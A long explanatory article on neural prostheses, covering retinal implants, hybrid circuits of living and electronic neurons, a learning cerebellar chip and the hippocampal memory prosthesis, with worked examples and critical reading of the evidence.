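On 22 July 2026, Science Corp. announced that PRIMA had received the CE mark, which allows the company to sell the device in 30 European countries. US approval was still pending. "We have a cochlear implant for vision now," Hodak said. The comparison is accurate about what the electronics replace, because both devices take over from dead sense cells and rely on living neurons for the rest.

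### Why more pixels may not be enough

PRIMA provides much sharper vision than Argus II, an earlier implant with 60 electrodes. Argus II users reached an acuity of 20/1,260, according to Christof Koch's Scientific American article *Cracking the Retinal Code*. Stanford is developing a chip with more than 10,000 pixels. But pixel size is not the only problem. Ho, Shmakov and Palanker (2020) note in *Decoding network-mediated retinal response to electrical stimulation* that early PRIMA users performed more slowly than sighted people viewing equally pixelated images.

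One likely reason is that the implant sends some wrong signals. Koch writes that the retina has about 20 types of ganglion cell, each specialised for a different task. "On" cells fire when a spot gets brighter and "off" cells when it gets darker. An electrode that excites both at once sends the brain contradictory signals, that the spot has become both brighter and darker.

Patients with light-driven retinal implants see bright shapes but not dark ones, according to Carleton and Oesch (2026) in *Inhibitory Circuits Can Restore OFF Pathway Responses in Retinal Prostheses*. To find out why, they applied implant-like pulses to the retinas of mice with a degenerative eye disease. Apart from one subtype, most "off" cells responded as if they were "on" cells. Smaller pixels would not correct this if each pixel still activated both kinds of cell.

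Which cells a device stimulates also matters. PRIMA stimulates bipolar cells, so the signal still passes through some of the retina's circuitry, and Holz and colleagues argue that this preserves part of the normal processing. Argus II stimulates ganglion cells directly and skips that processing. When several electrodes are active at once, it is hard to predict which ganglion cells will fire. *Precise control of neural activity using dynamically optimized electrical stimulation* tries to solve this problem by calculating the stimulation needed for a chosen pattern of activity.

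### A device that computes the retina's spikes

For *Retinal prosthetic strategy with the capacity to restore normal vision* (2012), Sheila Nirenberg and Chethan Pandarinath built an encoder, a set of equations that takes an image and calculates the spikes a healthy retina would send to the brain. A small projector turned these spikes into pulses of light. The ganglion cells of their blind mice contained channelrhodopsin-2, a light-sensitive protein, so each pulse could make a cell fire.

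A simple equation for one ganglion cell shows how this can work. Many researchers use a linear–nonlinear model, which adds up the brightness of nearby points at recent moments, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the total into a firing rate. For an "on" cell, suppose that

total = centre now − 0.6 × centre 50 milliseconds ago − 0.4 × surroundings

and that the cell fires four spikes per second for each unit of a positive total, and none for a negative one. Under a steady, even brightness of 10, the total is 10 − 6 − 4 = 0, so the cell is silent. If the centre suddenly brightens to 30, the total jumps to 20 and the cell fires at 80 spikes per second. If the centre stays at 30, the total falls to 8 and the rate to 32. If the centre instead drops from 10 to 0, the total is −10 and the cell stays silent. An "off" cell with all the signs reversed would fire at 40 spikes per second.

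Retina Today's *Researchers Decipher the Retina's Neural Code to Create Novel Prosthetic Device* describes how Nirenberg and Pandarinath tested the encoder. They showed films of natural scenes to normal mouse retinas and recorded the ganglion cells' spikes. When they showed the same films to blind retinas through the device, the spikes closely matched the normal ones. When they used the same projector without the encoder, the blind retinas' cells still fired, but in the wrong patterns. The improvement therefore came from the encoder's equations, not from the light source or the protein.

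In a behavioural test, blind mice with the device could follow a moving pattern. The evidence about faces came from a computer that reconstructed pictures from the encoder's output. It shows that the output contained enough information to draw a face, but not whether a mouse could recognise one. Some reports went beyond this evidence, such as Retina Today's statement that the device let the animals "discern facial features".

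The mouse device is closer to replacing neurons than PRIMA is, because its encoder does the work of the photoreceptors and of all the neurons between them and the optic nerve. This includes the ganglion cells' own calculation, so these cells do little except pass the spikes on. The comparison with healthy retinas tests the spikes directly, so the result doesn't depend on how well the animal's brain can adapt.

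A blind patient's encoder would have to be based on recordings from other people's retinas, since nobody can record how the patient's own photoreceptors used to drive the ganglion cells. If human retinas differ from one another as the flies' H1 cells did, the patient's brain would have to adjust to the encoder's signals.

Evidence from people is still limited. In 2012, NewYork-Presbyterian said in a press release that the researchers had also worked out the code of the monkey retina and hoped to test a human device quickly. Nirenberg's company, Bionic Sight, now combines a gene therapy with glasses that generate the code (Foundation Fighting Blindness, 2023). Its early-stage trial was still recruiting in January 2026, according to CenterWatch's *BS01 in Patients With Retinitis Pigmentosa*.

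He et al. describe a test of a similar idea for touch, using electrodes in an amputee's remaining arm nerves. A program simulated how a fingertip's nerve fibres would respond to pressure, and the researchers based the stimulation on those simulated spikes. The amputee's reaction speed when judging an object's softness was 56% higher than with stimulation that simply grew stronger with pressure. But each electrode still excites many fibres at once, so the nerve doesn't receive the separate spike trains that the program calculated.

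The retinal encoder gets its input from a camera, so unlike a replacement for a neuron deeper in the brain, it doesn't have to detect the spikes of living cells.

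## Electronic neurons connected to living circuits

A device that replaces a neuron in a circuit has to record from living cells as well as stimulate them. Researchers have mostly tried this with a few cells at a time, using an electrode inside each living cell and a technique called the dynamic clamp.

### The dynamic clamp

A dynamic clamp makes a living cell behave as if it had an ion channel, a synapse or a neighbour that isn't there. It works as a loop:

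1. An electrode inside the cell measures its voltage, V.
2. A converter turns the voltage into a number and passes it to a computer.
3. The computer works out how far the missing channel or synapse would be open at that moment, which gives its conductance, g.
4. The computer calculates the current that would flow into the cell, which is g × (E − V), where E is the voltage at which that current stops.
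5. A second converter turns the answer into a real current, and the electrode injects it.
6. The cell's voltage changes, and the loop starts again.

Suppose an artificial inhibitory synapse has a conductance of 10 nanosiemens and a reversal potential, E, of −80 millivolts. When the cell is at −50 millivolts, the computer injects −0.3 nanoamps, which pulls the voltage down. At −70 millivolts it injects only −0.1 nanoamps, and at −80 it injects nothing. A simpler device that always injected −0.3 nanoamps could push the cell well below −80 millivolts, which a real synapse of this kind could not do.

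The loop has to run many times during each spike, and ordinary computers are fast enough to do this. In *Control of Phasic Firing by a Background Leak Current*, a Pentium 4 desktop computer added a missing potassium current to neurons from a bird's brain and updated it every 100 microseconds. *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs* describes a faster system for retinal cells, built with an FPGA, a digital chip whose internal wiring the user can configure. This system updated the current every 25 microseconds, or about 40 times during a one-millisecond spike.

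To stand in for a whole neuron, the computer also runs a model of that neuron. The living cells' voltages determine the model's inputs, and the model's spikes activate artificial synapses onto the living cells. But all the current enters a living cell at the electrode's tip, usually in the cell body, no matter where real synapses would be. The dynamic clamp therefore can't reproduce the way neighbouring synapses on one dendrite strengthen each other.

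### A computed neuron in a lobster's stomach circuit

A small cluster of neurons controls the movements of a lobster's stomach. One circuit in this cluster, the pyloric circuit, produces a steady rhythm with about a dozen cells, including one AB cell, two PD cells, one LP cell and eight PY cells. Researchers can identify these cells in every animal and know how they connect. The LP and PD cells inhibit each other, so they fire bursts of spikes alternately.

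In the early 1990s Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues connected a computed LP cell to this circuit (*Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*). The model used Hodgkin-Huxley-style equations based on measurements from crabs. It ran on a digital signal processor, a chip designed for fast arithmetic, inside a Macintosh. The processor solved 10 to 15 equations every 0.7 milliseconds, read the living cells' voltages and set the currents to inject.

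The researchers joined the model and a living PD cell with artificial inhibitory synapses in both directions, then adjusted the model until it fired at the same point in each cycle as the real LP cell. When they increased one of the model's conductances, it fired more spikes per burst. The PD cells responded much as they would to spikes from a living neighbour, starting their next burst later and slowing the whole rhythm.

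In another test, the model inhibited an AB cell and a PY cell with the same spikes. In both cells, each successive spike in a burst had a larger effect, probably for different reasons. The PY cell's voltage was rising, which increased the voltage driving the inhibitory current. The AB cell's voltage was falling, which should have weakened the effect, but its own channels were probably closing, so a given current changed its voltage more. Neither result had to be programmed, because the living cells combined the artificial input with their own currents.

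This conventional processor worked in real time and affected neighbouring living cells realistically. The real LP cell was still alive and connected, so the processor did not replace it. The hardware could also handle only two living cells at once, and the researchers had tuned the model by hand to fit the rhythm.

### Taking the living cell out

According to a 1999 news release from the University of California, San Diego, a team there removed crucial living neurons from the circuit, which disturbed its rhythm, and then added an electronic neuron, which restored the normal rhythm. "We've created lobster 'epilepsy' and then cured it," said Henry Abarbanel, a member of the team. Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000) published the team's work on these mixed circuits in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*. *A Modeling Approach on Why Simple Central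 Pattern Generators Are Built of Irregular Neurons*, a later study, cites experiments in which the team's type of model successfully replaced a damaged neuron in the pyloric circuit.

The San Diego device was an analogue circuit. Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, describe how it works. The earlier version had three changing quantities and a later one had four. Two of the equations are

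rate of change of x = ay + bx² − cx³ − dz + I

rate of change of z = μ(S(x + h) − z)

Here x is the cell's voltage, y is a fast current, z is a slow current and I is a constant input. The other letters are fixed numbers. Because μ is only about 0.002, z changes slowly. It builds up while the cell is firing and works against x until the burst stops, then drains away until the next burst can start. The fourth quantity changes even more slowly and makes some bursts longer than others.

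The circuit represents each quantity in the equations as a continuously changing voltage, and it has no program or clock. Cheap standard components add, multiply and accumulate the voltages. These components can be off by about 5%, so the circuit only approximately solves the equations.

The lobster cells are chaotic when isolated. They burst at irregular intervals, and tiny differences between two cells grow over time. Such errors would therefore soon make even a nearly perfect copy of an isolated cell fire at different times from the original.

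Pinto and colleagues joined two electronic neurons with an electrical link whose strength could be set from −1 to 1. Without the link, the neurons burst independently. At a strength of 0.2 most of their bursts coincided, and at 0.3 the bursts also became regular. At 0.6 the individual spikes coincided too. With a negative link, which doesn't occur in nature, the two burst alternately. Pairs of living lobster cells had behaved in much the same way, although the researchers could test far fewer strengths on them.

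So in this circuit, the neighbours correct the device's errors by pulling it back into step whenever it bursts a little early or late. This helps to explain how a device with a handful of equations and inaccurate parts could restore the rhythm. It also makes the test easier to pass, because the electronic neuron only had to burst at roughly the right point in a repeating cycle. The hypothetical whisker cell has to signal events that don't repeat on schedule, and its neighbours can't provide the timing of a touch.

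The electronic neuron in the lobster circuit therefore drove the living neurons around it well enough to restore a rhythm. This did not require showing that it sent the same spikes the lost cell would have sent, and its fixed components could not learn. In 1999 the team next aimed to replace the other neurons one by one.

### Mammalian cells

Le Masson and colleagues used a hybrid circuit in 2002 to study the thalamus. They connected living relay cells, which pass signals from the eye to the cortex, to artificial cells that inhibited them in return. When the researchers strengthened this inhibition, the relay cells' spikes followed the simulated signals from the eye less closely, as happens during sleep. The artificial cells worked in real time and changed the living cells' activity, but the experiment was meant to show how the circuit works, not to test whether the artificial cells matched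 particular lost ones.

*An FPGA-Based Silicon Neuronal Network with Selectable Excitability Silicon Neurons* cites Le Masson and colleagues for networks of silicon and living neurons. Silicon neurons are usually chips that mix analogue and digital circuits, according to *Microfluidic Neurons, a New Way in Neuromorphic Engineering?*, so this work is probably weak evidence about conventional processors. *Corticothalamic Synaptic Noise as a Mechanism for Selective Attention in Thalamic Neurons* describes a later experiment that did use a conventional processor. Researchers modified NEURON, a standard program for simulating neurons, to run in real time on a Windows computer. The program fed artificial synaptic inputs to living thalamic cells 10,000 to 20,000 times a second.

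Living cells also change during an experiment. *Slow Noise in the Period of a Biological Oscillator Underlies Gradual Trends and Abrupt Transitions in Phasic Relationships in Hybrid Neural Networks* examines pairs in which a living neuron and a computed one inhibited each other. The living neuron's natural rhythm drifted slowly, which produced both gradual trends and sudden jumps in the timing between the two. A device that matches its neighbours at first may therefore stop matching them as they drift, even if the device works perfectly.

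### Solid-state neurons

The lobster device imitated a cell's overall behaviour, but Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal solid state neurons*, tried to copy the ion channels of individual cells. Their analogue chip has a small circuit for each type of channel, and adjustable currents and voltages set how strongly and how quickly each channel responds.

To find the right settings, the researchers injected a fluctuating current into a living rat neuron and recorded its voltage for about a second. A program then searched for the settings that made the chip's equations match the recording, and used them to predict what the cell would do next. They did this for a cell from CA1, a region of the hippocampus, and for a neuron from the brain stem that helps to control breathing. The researchers hope artificial respiratory neurons could one day treat heart failure by restoring the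 link between breathing and heart rhythm.

Abu-Hassan and colleagues report that the predictions agreed with the living cells' voltages by 94 to 97% across 60 different currents. This figure is 100% minus the typical (root-mean-square) error, expressed as a percentage of the full height of the voltage swings. Spikes have little effect on it because they are so short. If a cell fired ten triangular spikes a second, each 2 milliseconds wide, a model that matched the voltage perfectly between spikes but never fired would still score about 92%.

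The spike times matched much less well than the voltage traces. The paper's spike coincidence factor, a measure similar to the score in the prediction competitions, was 29% and 43% in two tests of the CA1 cell, and 71% and 56% in two tests of the respiratory cell. Part of the shortfall may come from random variation in the cells. The factor was much higher, at 97% and 91%, when the researchers fitted a simpler version to a computed Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, which has no such variation and whose equations closely resemble the chip's. A copy that gets most of the CA1 cell's spike times wrong would be a poor replacement, even if its voltage trace looks similar.

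The predictions for living cells came from a computer that solved the chip's equations, not from the chip. In a separate test with three types of channel, the equations described the chip's behaviour well. The accuracy figures are therefore at least as much evidence about a program on a conventional processor as about the analogue hardware. The experiment tested only offline prediction, and only for current injected into the cell body. Abu-Hassan and colleagues say modelling active dendrites would require at least one more compartment.

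The chip's clearest advantage is its low power consumption. The respiratory neuron used 139 nanowatts while firing 240 times a second, or 579 trillionths of a joule per spike. According to the paper, an equivalent digital version would use a billion times more power. That would be 139 watts, roughly what a desktop computer uses, so the comparison seems to assume that a whole computer simulates one neuron. A processor that simulated thousands of neurons would use far less power for each.

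### A chip that learns to blink

None of these devices learned anything. A simple test of learning involves the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. If an animal repeatedly hears a tone just before a puff of air hits its eye, it learns to blink at the tone. If the tone then comes without the puff, the response fades. Animals with damage to the relevant part of the cerebellum can't learn to blink at the tone.

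Researchers gave this ability to anaesthetised rats in two studies, *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System* (Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues, 2014) and *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis* (Hogri, Bamford and colleagues, 2015). Anaesthesia stops rats from learning or producing the response, so every blink came from the device. Electrodes picked up activity related to the tone and the puff in two groups of neurons that send signals to the cerebellum. Another electrode closed the eyelid by stimulating its motor neurons.

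Both devices store what they learn in a single number, w, which represents the strength of one synapse. With the settings from one of Herreros and colleagues' simulations, a tone starts a signal at height w, and the signal falls to half that height over 350 milliseconds. If the signal drops below 0.2 in that time, the device triggers a blink.

At first w is 0.5, so the signal falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which is still too high to trigger a blink. Each time the device detects a tone and a puff together, it lowers w. When w is 0.4, the signal reaches the 0.2 needed for a blink at the end of the 350 milliseconds. When w is 0.3, the signal reaches 0.2 after about 233 milliseconds if it falls in a straight line. Training therefore first makes the blink possible and then makes it earlier. When the tone comes without the puff, w rises again and the blinks disappear.

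Hogri and colleagues tested their chip on three rats, with the puff arriving 300 milliseconds after the start of the tone:

| Rat | Tones detected | Puffs detected | First blink | Blinks late in training | Average delay after the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 71% | 93% | trial 53 | 45% of trials | 313 ms |
| 20 | 40% | 29% | trial 56 | 22.5% of trials | 342 ms |
| 21 | 55% | 43% | trial 17 | 50% of trials | 169 ms |

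The differences come mainly from how well the chip detected signals from the living cells. A tone that the chip missed could not cause a blink. In rat 15 the researchers recorded the puff from a different place, where it was easier to detect. In rat 21 the chip detected a false puff about once a second, so it learned too quickly, blinked too early and never fully unlearned the response. Herreros and colleagues had a similar problem in their single rat, where background activity in the puff channel drifted during the experiment. They then designed a version that recalibrates itself every 150 seconds and tested it on recorded signals.

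The blinks in rats 15 and 20 began at about the time of the puff or slightly later. An intact animal starts to blink 100 to 200 milliseconds before the puff, early enough to protect the eye. The chip also learned faster than a rat, which needs 300 to 500 trials, because the researchers had set it to learn within 60.

These two cerebellar devices are the only ones described here that changed with experience while connected to a living brain. But each had only one adjustable synapse, while the real cerebellum may use hundreds of thousands for the same task. They also forced the eyelid shut with a fixed burst of pulses instead of the graded signals the cerebellum would have sent. Hogri and colleagues call their system a proxy for the circuit, and it performed one of the circuit's functions without copying any of its neurons.

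They compare their approach with models fitted to recordings, such as the one in the hippocampal prosthesis. A fitted model can preserve what an individual has already learned but can't learn anything new. Their chip can learn new things but doesn't preserve earlier learning. A replacement would need both abilities to keep behaving as the lost neuron would have.

Hogri and colleagues' chip mixed analogue and digital circuits and stored w as a voltage, so it was not a conventional processor either. The rule doesn't require such a chip, however, because a program can update w with only a few additions and comparisons.

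### Why engineers choose analogue circuits

Pinto and colleagues chose analogue hardware for practical reasons. At the time, solving their equations digitally was slow, because the processor had to take time steps short enough to capture the spikes while also following changes hundreds of times slower. A digital device also needs converters between its numbers and the cell's voltages. Analogue neurons were cheap, and many could run side by side.

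Speed is much less of a constraint now. A processor core running the 8,000-number model of a cortical cell could compute each millisecond of activity in about 4 microseconds, well within even the 25-microsecond loop. Power is the bigger problem inside the body. Power consumption and heat are significant barriers to putting fast processors in implants, according to He and colleagues.

One possible answer is the memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has previously passed through it. It can store the strength of a synapse and multiply a signal by it in the same place, which avoids the constant fetching from memory that slows large simulations. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (Mo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires the memristors in a memory prosthesis to vary by less than 5% from one change to the next and to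 survive more than a billion changes. These are design targets, not results from devices joined to living cells. A billion changes would last 32 years at one a second, but less than four months at a hundred a second.

Better chips would still need electrodes. Mo and colleagues' design requires at least 16 channels that record and stimulate at the same time, while the hypothetical whisker cell has 8,000 synapses and 3,000 targets.

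## The hippocampal prosthesis: the model, the chip and the animal tests

Since the early 2000s, Theodore Berger, Dong Song and Vasilis Marmarelis at the University of Southern California (USC) and Samuel Deadwyler and Robert Hampson at Wake Forest School of Medicine have been developing a prosthesis for the hippocampus. The lobster's electronic neuron only had to keep a rhythm going, but this device must pass on information that changes from moment to moment. A conventional processor can easily do the calculations, and stimulation based on them has improved the memory of rats and monkeys. But some of the most striking results probably came from replaying stored patterns, and only calculating the stimulation live from ongoing brain activity would show that a device had taken over the cells' work.

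Signals pass through the hippocampus in stages. They arrive from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex and travel through three regions, the dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1, before leaving for the rest of the brain. If CA3 can no longer drive CA1, the prosthesis is meant to bridge the gap:

1. Electrodes record the spikes of living CA3 cells.
2. A model predicts the spikes that healthy CA1 cells would have fired in response.
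3. Other electrodes stimulate CA1 in the predicted pattern.

### The model

The researchers call their model a multi-input, multi-output model, or MIMO model, because it takes the spike trains of many CA3 cells and predicts those of many CA1 cells. Song, Harway and colleagues (2014), in *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling*, build it from a separate small model for each CA1 cell:

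w = u(k, x) + a(h, y) + noise

The model cell fires whenever w reaches a threshold. The first term, u, is the effect of the CA3 spike trains x, and the kernels k are tables of numbers that weigh past spikes. The second term, a, is the after-effect of the cell's own past spikes y, with h giving its size at each delay. For a single CA3 cell, the input term is

u = k₀ + Σ k₁(τ) x(t − τ) + ΣΣ k₂(τ₁, τ₂) x(t − τ₁) x(t − τ₂)

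The model divides time into 2-millisecond bins, and x is 1 in a bin with a spike and 0 otherwise. The term k₁(τ) is the present effect of a spike that arrived τ ago. The product in the last sum is 1 only if there was a spike at both times, so k₂ gives the extra effect of a pair. The constant k₀ is the value of u with no input. With more than one CA3 cell, the model adds up the single-spike and pair terms of each cell.

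Suppose the threshold is 1, k₀ and the noise are zero, and a spike contributes 0.5 after 10 milliseconds and 0.3 after 30. Two spikes from the same CA3 cell, one 10 milliseconds ago and the other 30, contribute an extra 0.3 as a pair.

| Recent spikes | Single spikes | Pair | After-effect | w | CA1 cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA3 cell A, 10 ms ago | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | silent |
| Cell A, 10 and 30 ms ago | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.1 | fires |
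| Cell A 10 ms ago, cell B 30 ms ago | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | silent |
| Cell A, 10 and 30 ms ago, and the CA1 cell itself 6 ms ago | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 | silent |

In the second row, the CA1 cell fires only because of the pair term. Real synapses can behave like this because the second of two spikes in quick succession often releases more transmitter than the first.

The noise makes these outcomes probabilistic. If its standard deviation is 0.2, the cell in the second row fires 69% of the time and the one in the third row 16%.

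As the third row shows, the model can't represent neighbouring synapses that strengthen each other's effect. Song and colleagues left out terms for pairs of spikes from different CA3 cells, so inputs from different cells can only add up. The model is therefore a kind of point neuron, but a spike's effect can rise and fall in any way over two seconds, unlike in the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron.

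This flexibility would normally require far too many numbers. Two seconds contain 1,000 bins, which make about half a million possible pairs for each CA3 cell. With 26 CA3 cells, the researchers would have to estimate about 13 million numbers for each CA1 cell from about 13 minutes of recordings. They instead describe each kernel as a mixture of a few fixed curves, called Laguerre functions, which fade with time. With three curves, for example, each CA3 cell needs three numbers for its single spikes and six for its pairs, so 26 cells need only 234. The fitting procedure also penalises every input the model uses, so inputs that don't improve the predictions drop out. Mo and colleagues report that this pruning cut the number of free parameters about tenfold with no loss of accuracy.

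Song and colleagues' larger recording included 43 CA3 cells and 17 CA1 cells. With three curves per kernel, the program would do about 3.3 million multiplications a second, plus a little work to update the curves. A modern processor core can do hundreds of times that many.

### How much of a memory the predictions preserve

The group has tested rats mainly on a task called delayed non-match-to-sample:

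1. One lever appears, on the left or the right, and the rat presses it. This is the sample.
2. The lever withdraws. During a delay of between 1 and 30 seconds, the rat has to poke its nose into a device on the opposite wall.
3. Both levers appear, and the rat gets water if it presses the one it did not press before.

The rat therefore has to remember which side the first lever was on. If it forgets and guesses, it will be right half the time. Healthy rats make more mistakes as the delay gets longer.

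Song and colleagues recorded from two rats doing this task and fitted a MIMO model to each. They then trained a decoder to tell whether the sample lever was on the left or the right, using the spikes in the four seconds around the press. With the real CA1 spikes, the decoder was right on 100% of trials in one rat and 91.3% in the other. With the CA1 spikes that the MIMO model had predicted from CA3, it was right on 91% and 87.5%, respectively.

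The decoder used the same weights for the real and the predicted spikes, so the model had preserved the information in the form that the real cells used. The model also used one set of kernels for both levers and needed no label for which lever the rat had pressed, so it was calculating an output from its input rather than looking up one of two stored answers.

However, the side of a lever is only one bit of information. A decoder that is right 91% of the time extracts about 0.56 bits if mistakes are equally common on both sides. The model could get many individual spikes wrong and still pass this test. Song and colleagues also fitted it only to spikes from the two seconds before and after lever presses, so their results don't show how well it would predict CA1 while a rat explores a new room or sleeps.

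Even a complete recording of CA3 would miss some of CA1's input. He and colleagues note that CA1 combines its input from CA3 with input from the entorhinal cortex. In a model that receives only CA3 spikes, the effects of this second input are noise unless CA3's activity reflects them.

### Replacing CA3 in a slice

The group came closest to replacing cells outright in an early experiment outside the animal. The circuit from the dentate gyrus through CA3 to CA1 can keep working in a thin slice of hippocampus. The researchers cut CA3 out of this circuit and put in a chip that received the dentate gyrus's output, calculated CA3's response and stimulated the inputs to CA1. A 2008 keynote on Berger's project, *Implantable biomimetic electronics as neural prostheses for lost memory function*, reports that the hybrid circuit had "normal physiological properties".

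The chip calculated its output in real time from the signals arriving from the dentate gyrus. The researchers judged the result by the field potential in CA1, the combined electrical response of many cells. The experiment therefore shows that the chip drove CA1 as a whole in about the right way, but not that it gave individual cells the right inputs.

The device must also work out how strongly to stimulate CA1 to produce the predicted output, because the same pulse can have different effects at different times. Hsiao, Song and Berger (2013), in *Nonlinear dynamical model based control of in vitro hippocampal output*, fitted a second model, which predicts how CA1 responds to stimulation, and inverted it to calculate the pulse needed for a desired response. For example, a pulse of strength A might produce a response of 2A + A² in rested tissue, but 3A + A² if another pulse has just arrived.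 To get a response of 8, the device would need a pulse of strength 2 in rested tissue, since 4 + 4 = 8, but only about 1.7 shortly after another pulse. At each pulse, the program solves a quadratic equation like these, with coefficients that depend on the previous pulses.

Hsiao and colleagues tested this in rat slices with the circuit intact. They recorded how CA1 responded to signals that had come through the whole circuit, then tried to produce the same responses by stimulating CA1's inputs directly. The two sets of responses matched closely. The experiment had one input and one output, both field potentials, so it did not involve the harder problem of controlling many separate cells.

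The experiments on live rats used a simpler method. Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues (2013), in *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, turned the predicted CA1 spikes into pulses of 20 to 100 microamps. They chose the current by checking that it produced a response at neighbouring electrodes. Each pulse can affect many cells near the electrode's tip, so it is a much cruder signal than a spike from one cell.

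### Stimulating rats during the memory task

The researchers implanted 32 fine wires in each rat, 16 on each side of the brain, with half in CA3 and half in CA1. The CA1 activity that the model predicted for the moment the rat pressed the sample lever differed between successful and failed trials. The researchers called the two kinds of pattern strong and weak codes.

To test whether the codes predicted memory, the researchers had a computer adjust the difficulty mid-trial. When the model predicted a strong code, the computer could set a longer delay. According to Deadwyler and colleagues, rats did significantly better at delays of 40 to 60 seconds on these trials than when such delays came regardless of the code. On trials with weak codes, they did worse than usual. Randomly reassigning the model's coefficients removed the advantage. The model could therefore predict, before the delay began,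 whether the rat was likely to remember the lever.

The main stimulation results appeared in 2011. Nine trained rats received up to three seconds of patterned stimulation in CA1 as they pressed the sample lever. With delays of up to 60 seconds, they chose the correct lever significantly more often than on trials without stimulation. The same stimulation made no significant difference when it came three seconds after the press. Patterns from a model with scrambled coefficients didn't help either, and sometimes made performance worse. These controls make it unlikely that the current just made the rats more alert or CA1 more active in general.

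The researchers also gave rats a drug that stopped the hippocampus from working normally. In Neuroscience News' *Restoring Memory, Repairing Damaged Brains With An Artificial Hippocampus*, Berger says the rats still knew that pressing the levers produced water and that they had to alternate between them, but "could only remember whether they had pressed left or right for 5-10 seconds". Patterned stimulation let them remember for longer again.

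Later descriptions of this result sometimes overstate the evidence. The abstract of a 2012 paper, which USC posted on its website, says that blocking CA1 "abolished" successful behaviour and that stimulation "restored" it, but the drugged rats could still remember the lever for several seconds. The abstract also says the device restored long-term memory. Deadwyler and colleagues call the same task a test of short-term memory, which is more accurate because the rats had to remember the lever for no more than a minute.

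The later review *Memory Prosthesis* describes the rats' CA3–CA1 connections as "chemically lesioned", which suggests permanent damage, but the drug blocked the cells' function and left the cells in place. The review also gives success rates of over 90% with the device and under 50% without it. The second figure is doubtful because guessing would produce about 50%, and a rat that can remember the lever for 5 to 10 seconds should do better at short delays. A single figure also doesn't show the effect of the delay, which makes a large difference even in healthy rats.

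### Live prediction or replay?

A program that calculates each pulse from what CA3 has just done is doing the job of the missing connections, but one that replays a pattern from an earlier successful trial supplies the right output without calculating it. Replaying also requires a choice between the "left" and "right" patterns, and the computer that presents the levers already holds the correct answer. If that computer chooses the pattern, a good result might mean only that the experimenters had put the answer into the rat's brain.

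The system could work in real time. Deadwyler and colleagues report a lag of about 50 milliseconds between recording from CA3 and stimulating CA1. This is much longer than the delay at a synapse, but short compared with a lever press and the seconds of activity around it.

But the researchers also delivered strong codes on trials when CA3 had not produced the activity that leads to one. A live prediction could not have supplied these patterns, because when CA3's activity leads to a weak code, an accurate model predicts a weak code. A faithful replacement would then reproduce the rat's mistake. Stimulation that improves on a healthy rat's own performance must therefore use patterns from another source, such as earlier successful trials.

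The drug experiment is harder to classify. According to the abstract posted by USC, the researchers used the model's predictions to "mimic the patterns of activity observed in control conditions". This sounds more like replaying patterns from sessions without the drug than calculating new ones from the drugged rat's CA3, although it doesn't completely rule out the latter. If it was replay, the project's best-known result shows that CA1 can use an artificial signal, but not that the model took over the computation between CA3 and CA1.

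Stimulation also seems to change the living tissue. *A Nonlinear Model for Hippocampal Cognitive Prosthesis* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2012) describes five rats that received 25 to 30 stimulated trials per session for 15 sessions. Their performance gradually improved, even on trials without stimulation, where they did better than equally trained rats that had never received any. The device was switched off on those trials, so it can't have been supplying a missing signal. Deadwyler and colleagues found that after sessions with stimulation, a test pulse to CA3 produced a larger response in CA1 than before. This suggests that the synapses between the two regions had become stronger, which could explain the improvement.

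This is good news for treatment, since a device that strengthens the remaining synapses could help even when it isn't stimulating. But it complicates the question of whether a device can replace neurons, because some of the improvement in the stimulated rats came from living cells working better.

### From one rat to another

In the clearest case of real-time prediction in live animals, Deadwyler and colleagues sent the model's output to a different rat. They paired well-trained "donor" rats with "recipients" that had learned to press the levers but had never had to remember one for more than about three seconds. The two rats worked in separate chambers, where the same lever appeared at the same time. Whenever the model calculated a strong code from the donor's CA3 activity, the stimulator delivered the pattern to the recipient's CA1 as the recipient pressed its own lever. The recipient then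 faced a delay of 8, 12 or 16 seconds. The researchers left out the stimulation on half of these trials for comparison.

The experiment used six donors and five recipients. All five recipients did significantly better with the stimulation, but still worse than fully trained rats without it. Scrambled patterns, patterns delivered three seconds late and patterns derived from the recipient's own CA1 activity did not help. The recipient's own patterns may have failed because a rat that has never faced a delay has not yet learned to produce strong codes.

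The recipient had just pressed the same lever itself, so the donor gave it no information that it lacked, although Deadwyler and colleagues describe this as the transfer of a memory. The stimulation helped the recipient remember which lever it had pressed, either because the pattern represented that particular lever or because it made CA1 store whatever the rat was doing at the time. None of the three controls separates these explanations. The researchers could test them by sending the "left" pattern when the recipient has just pressed the right lever. If the pattern represents the lever, the rat should later make the wrong choice. If it only helps with storage, the rat should do better than usual.

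The experiment also suggests that the stimulation doesn't depend much on the identity of individual cells. The recipient's cells had never received signals from the donor's, and the pattern arrived one to three seconds after the model detected the strong code in the donor. Yet patterns from two different donors helped one recipient about equally. In flies, by contrast, the differences between individuals' codes mattered considerably. The likely explanation for the rat result is that stimulation through eight electrodes on each side controls where in CA1 there is activity and roughly when, but not which cells fire. That may be enough to help a rat remember one of two levers, but probably not to distinguish thousands of memories that involve many of the same cells.

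### Monkeys

Hampson, Song and colleagues moved on to monkeys in *Facilitation of Memory Encoding in Primate Hippocampus by a Neuroprosthesis* (2013). The animals saw an item and, after a delay, had to pick it out from among several. The researchers fitted a MIMO model to CA3 and CA1 recordings, identified the patterns that came before correct choices, and delivered them to CA1 while the monkey was looking at the item. This improved performance on the more difficult trials.

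This was a more demanding test than the one in rats because the monkeys had to remember more than the side of a lever. But their hippocampus was working, so the stimulation assisted CA3 and CA1 rather than replacing them. The stimulation also raised performance above normal, which an accurate copy of the connection between the two regions would not do.

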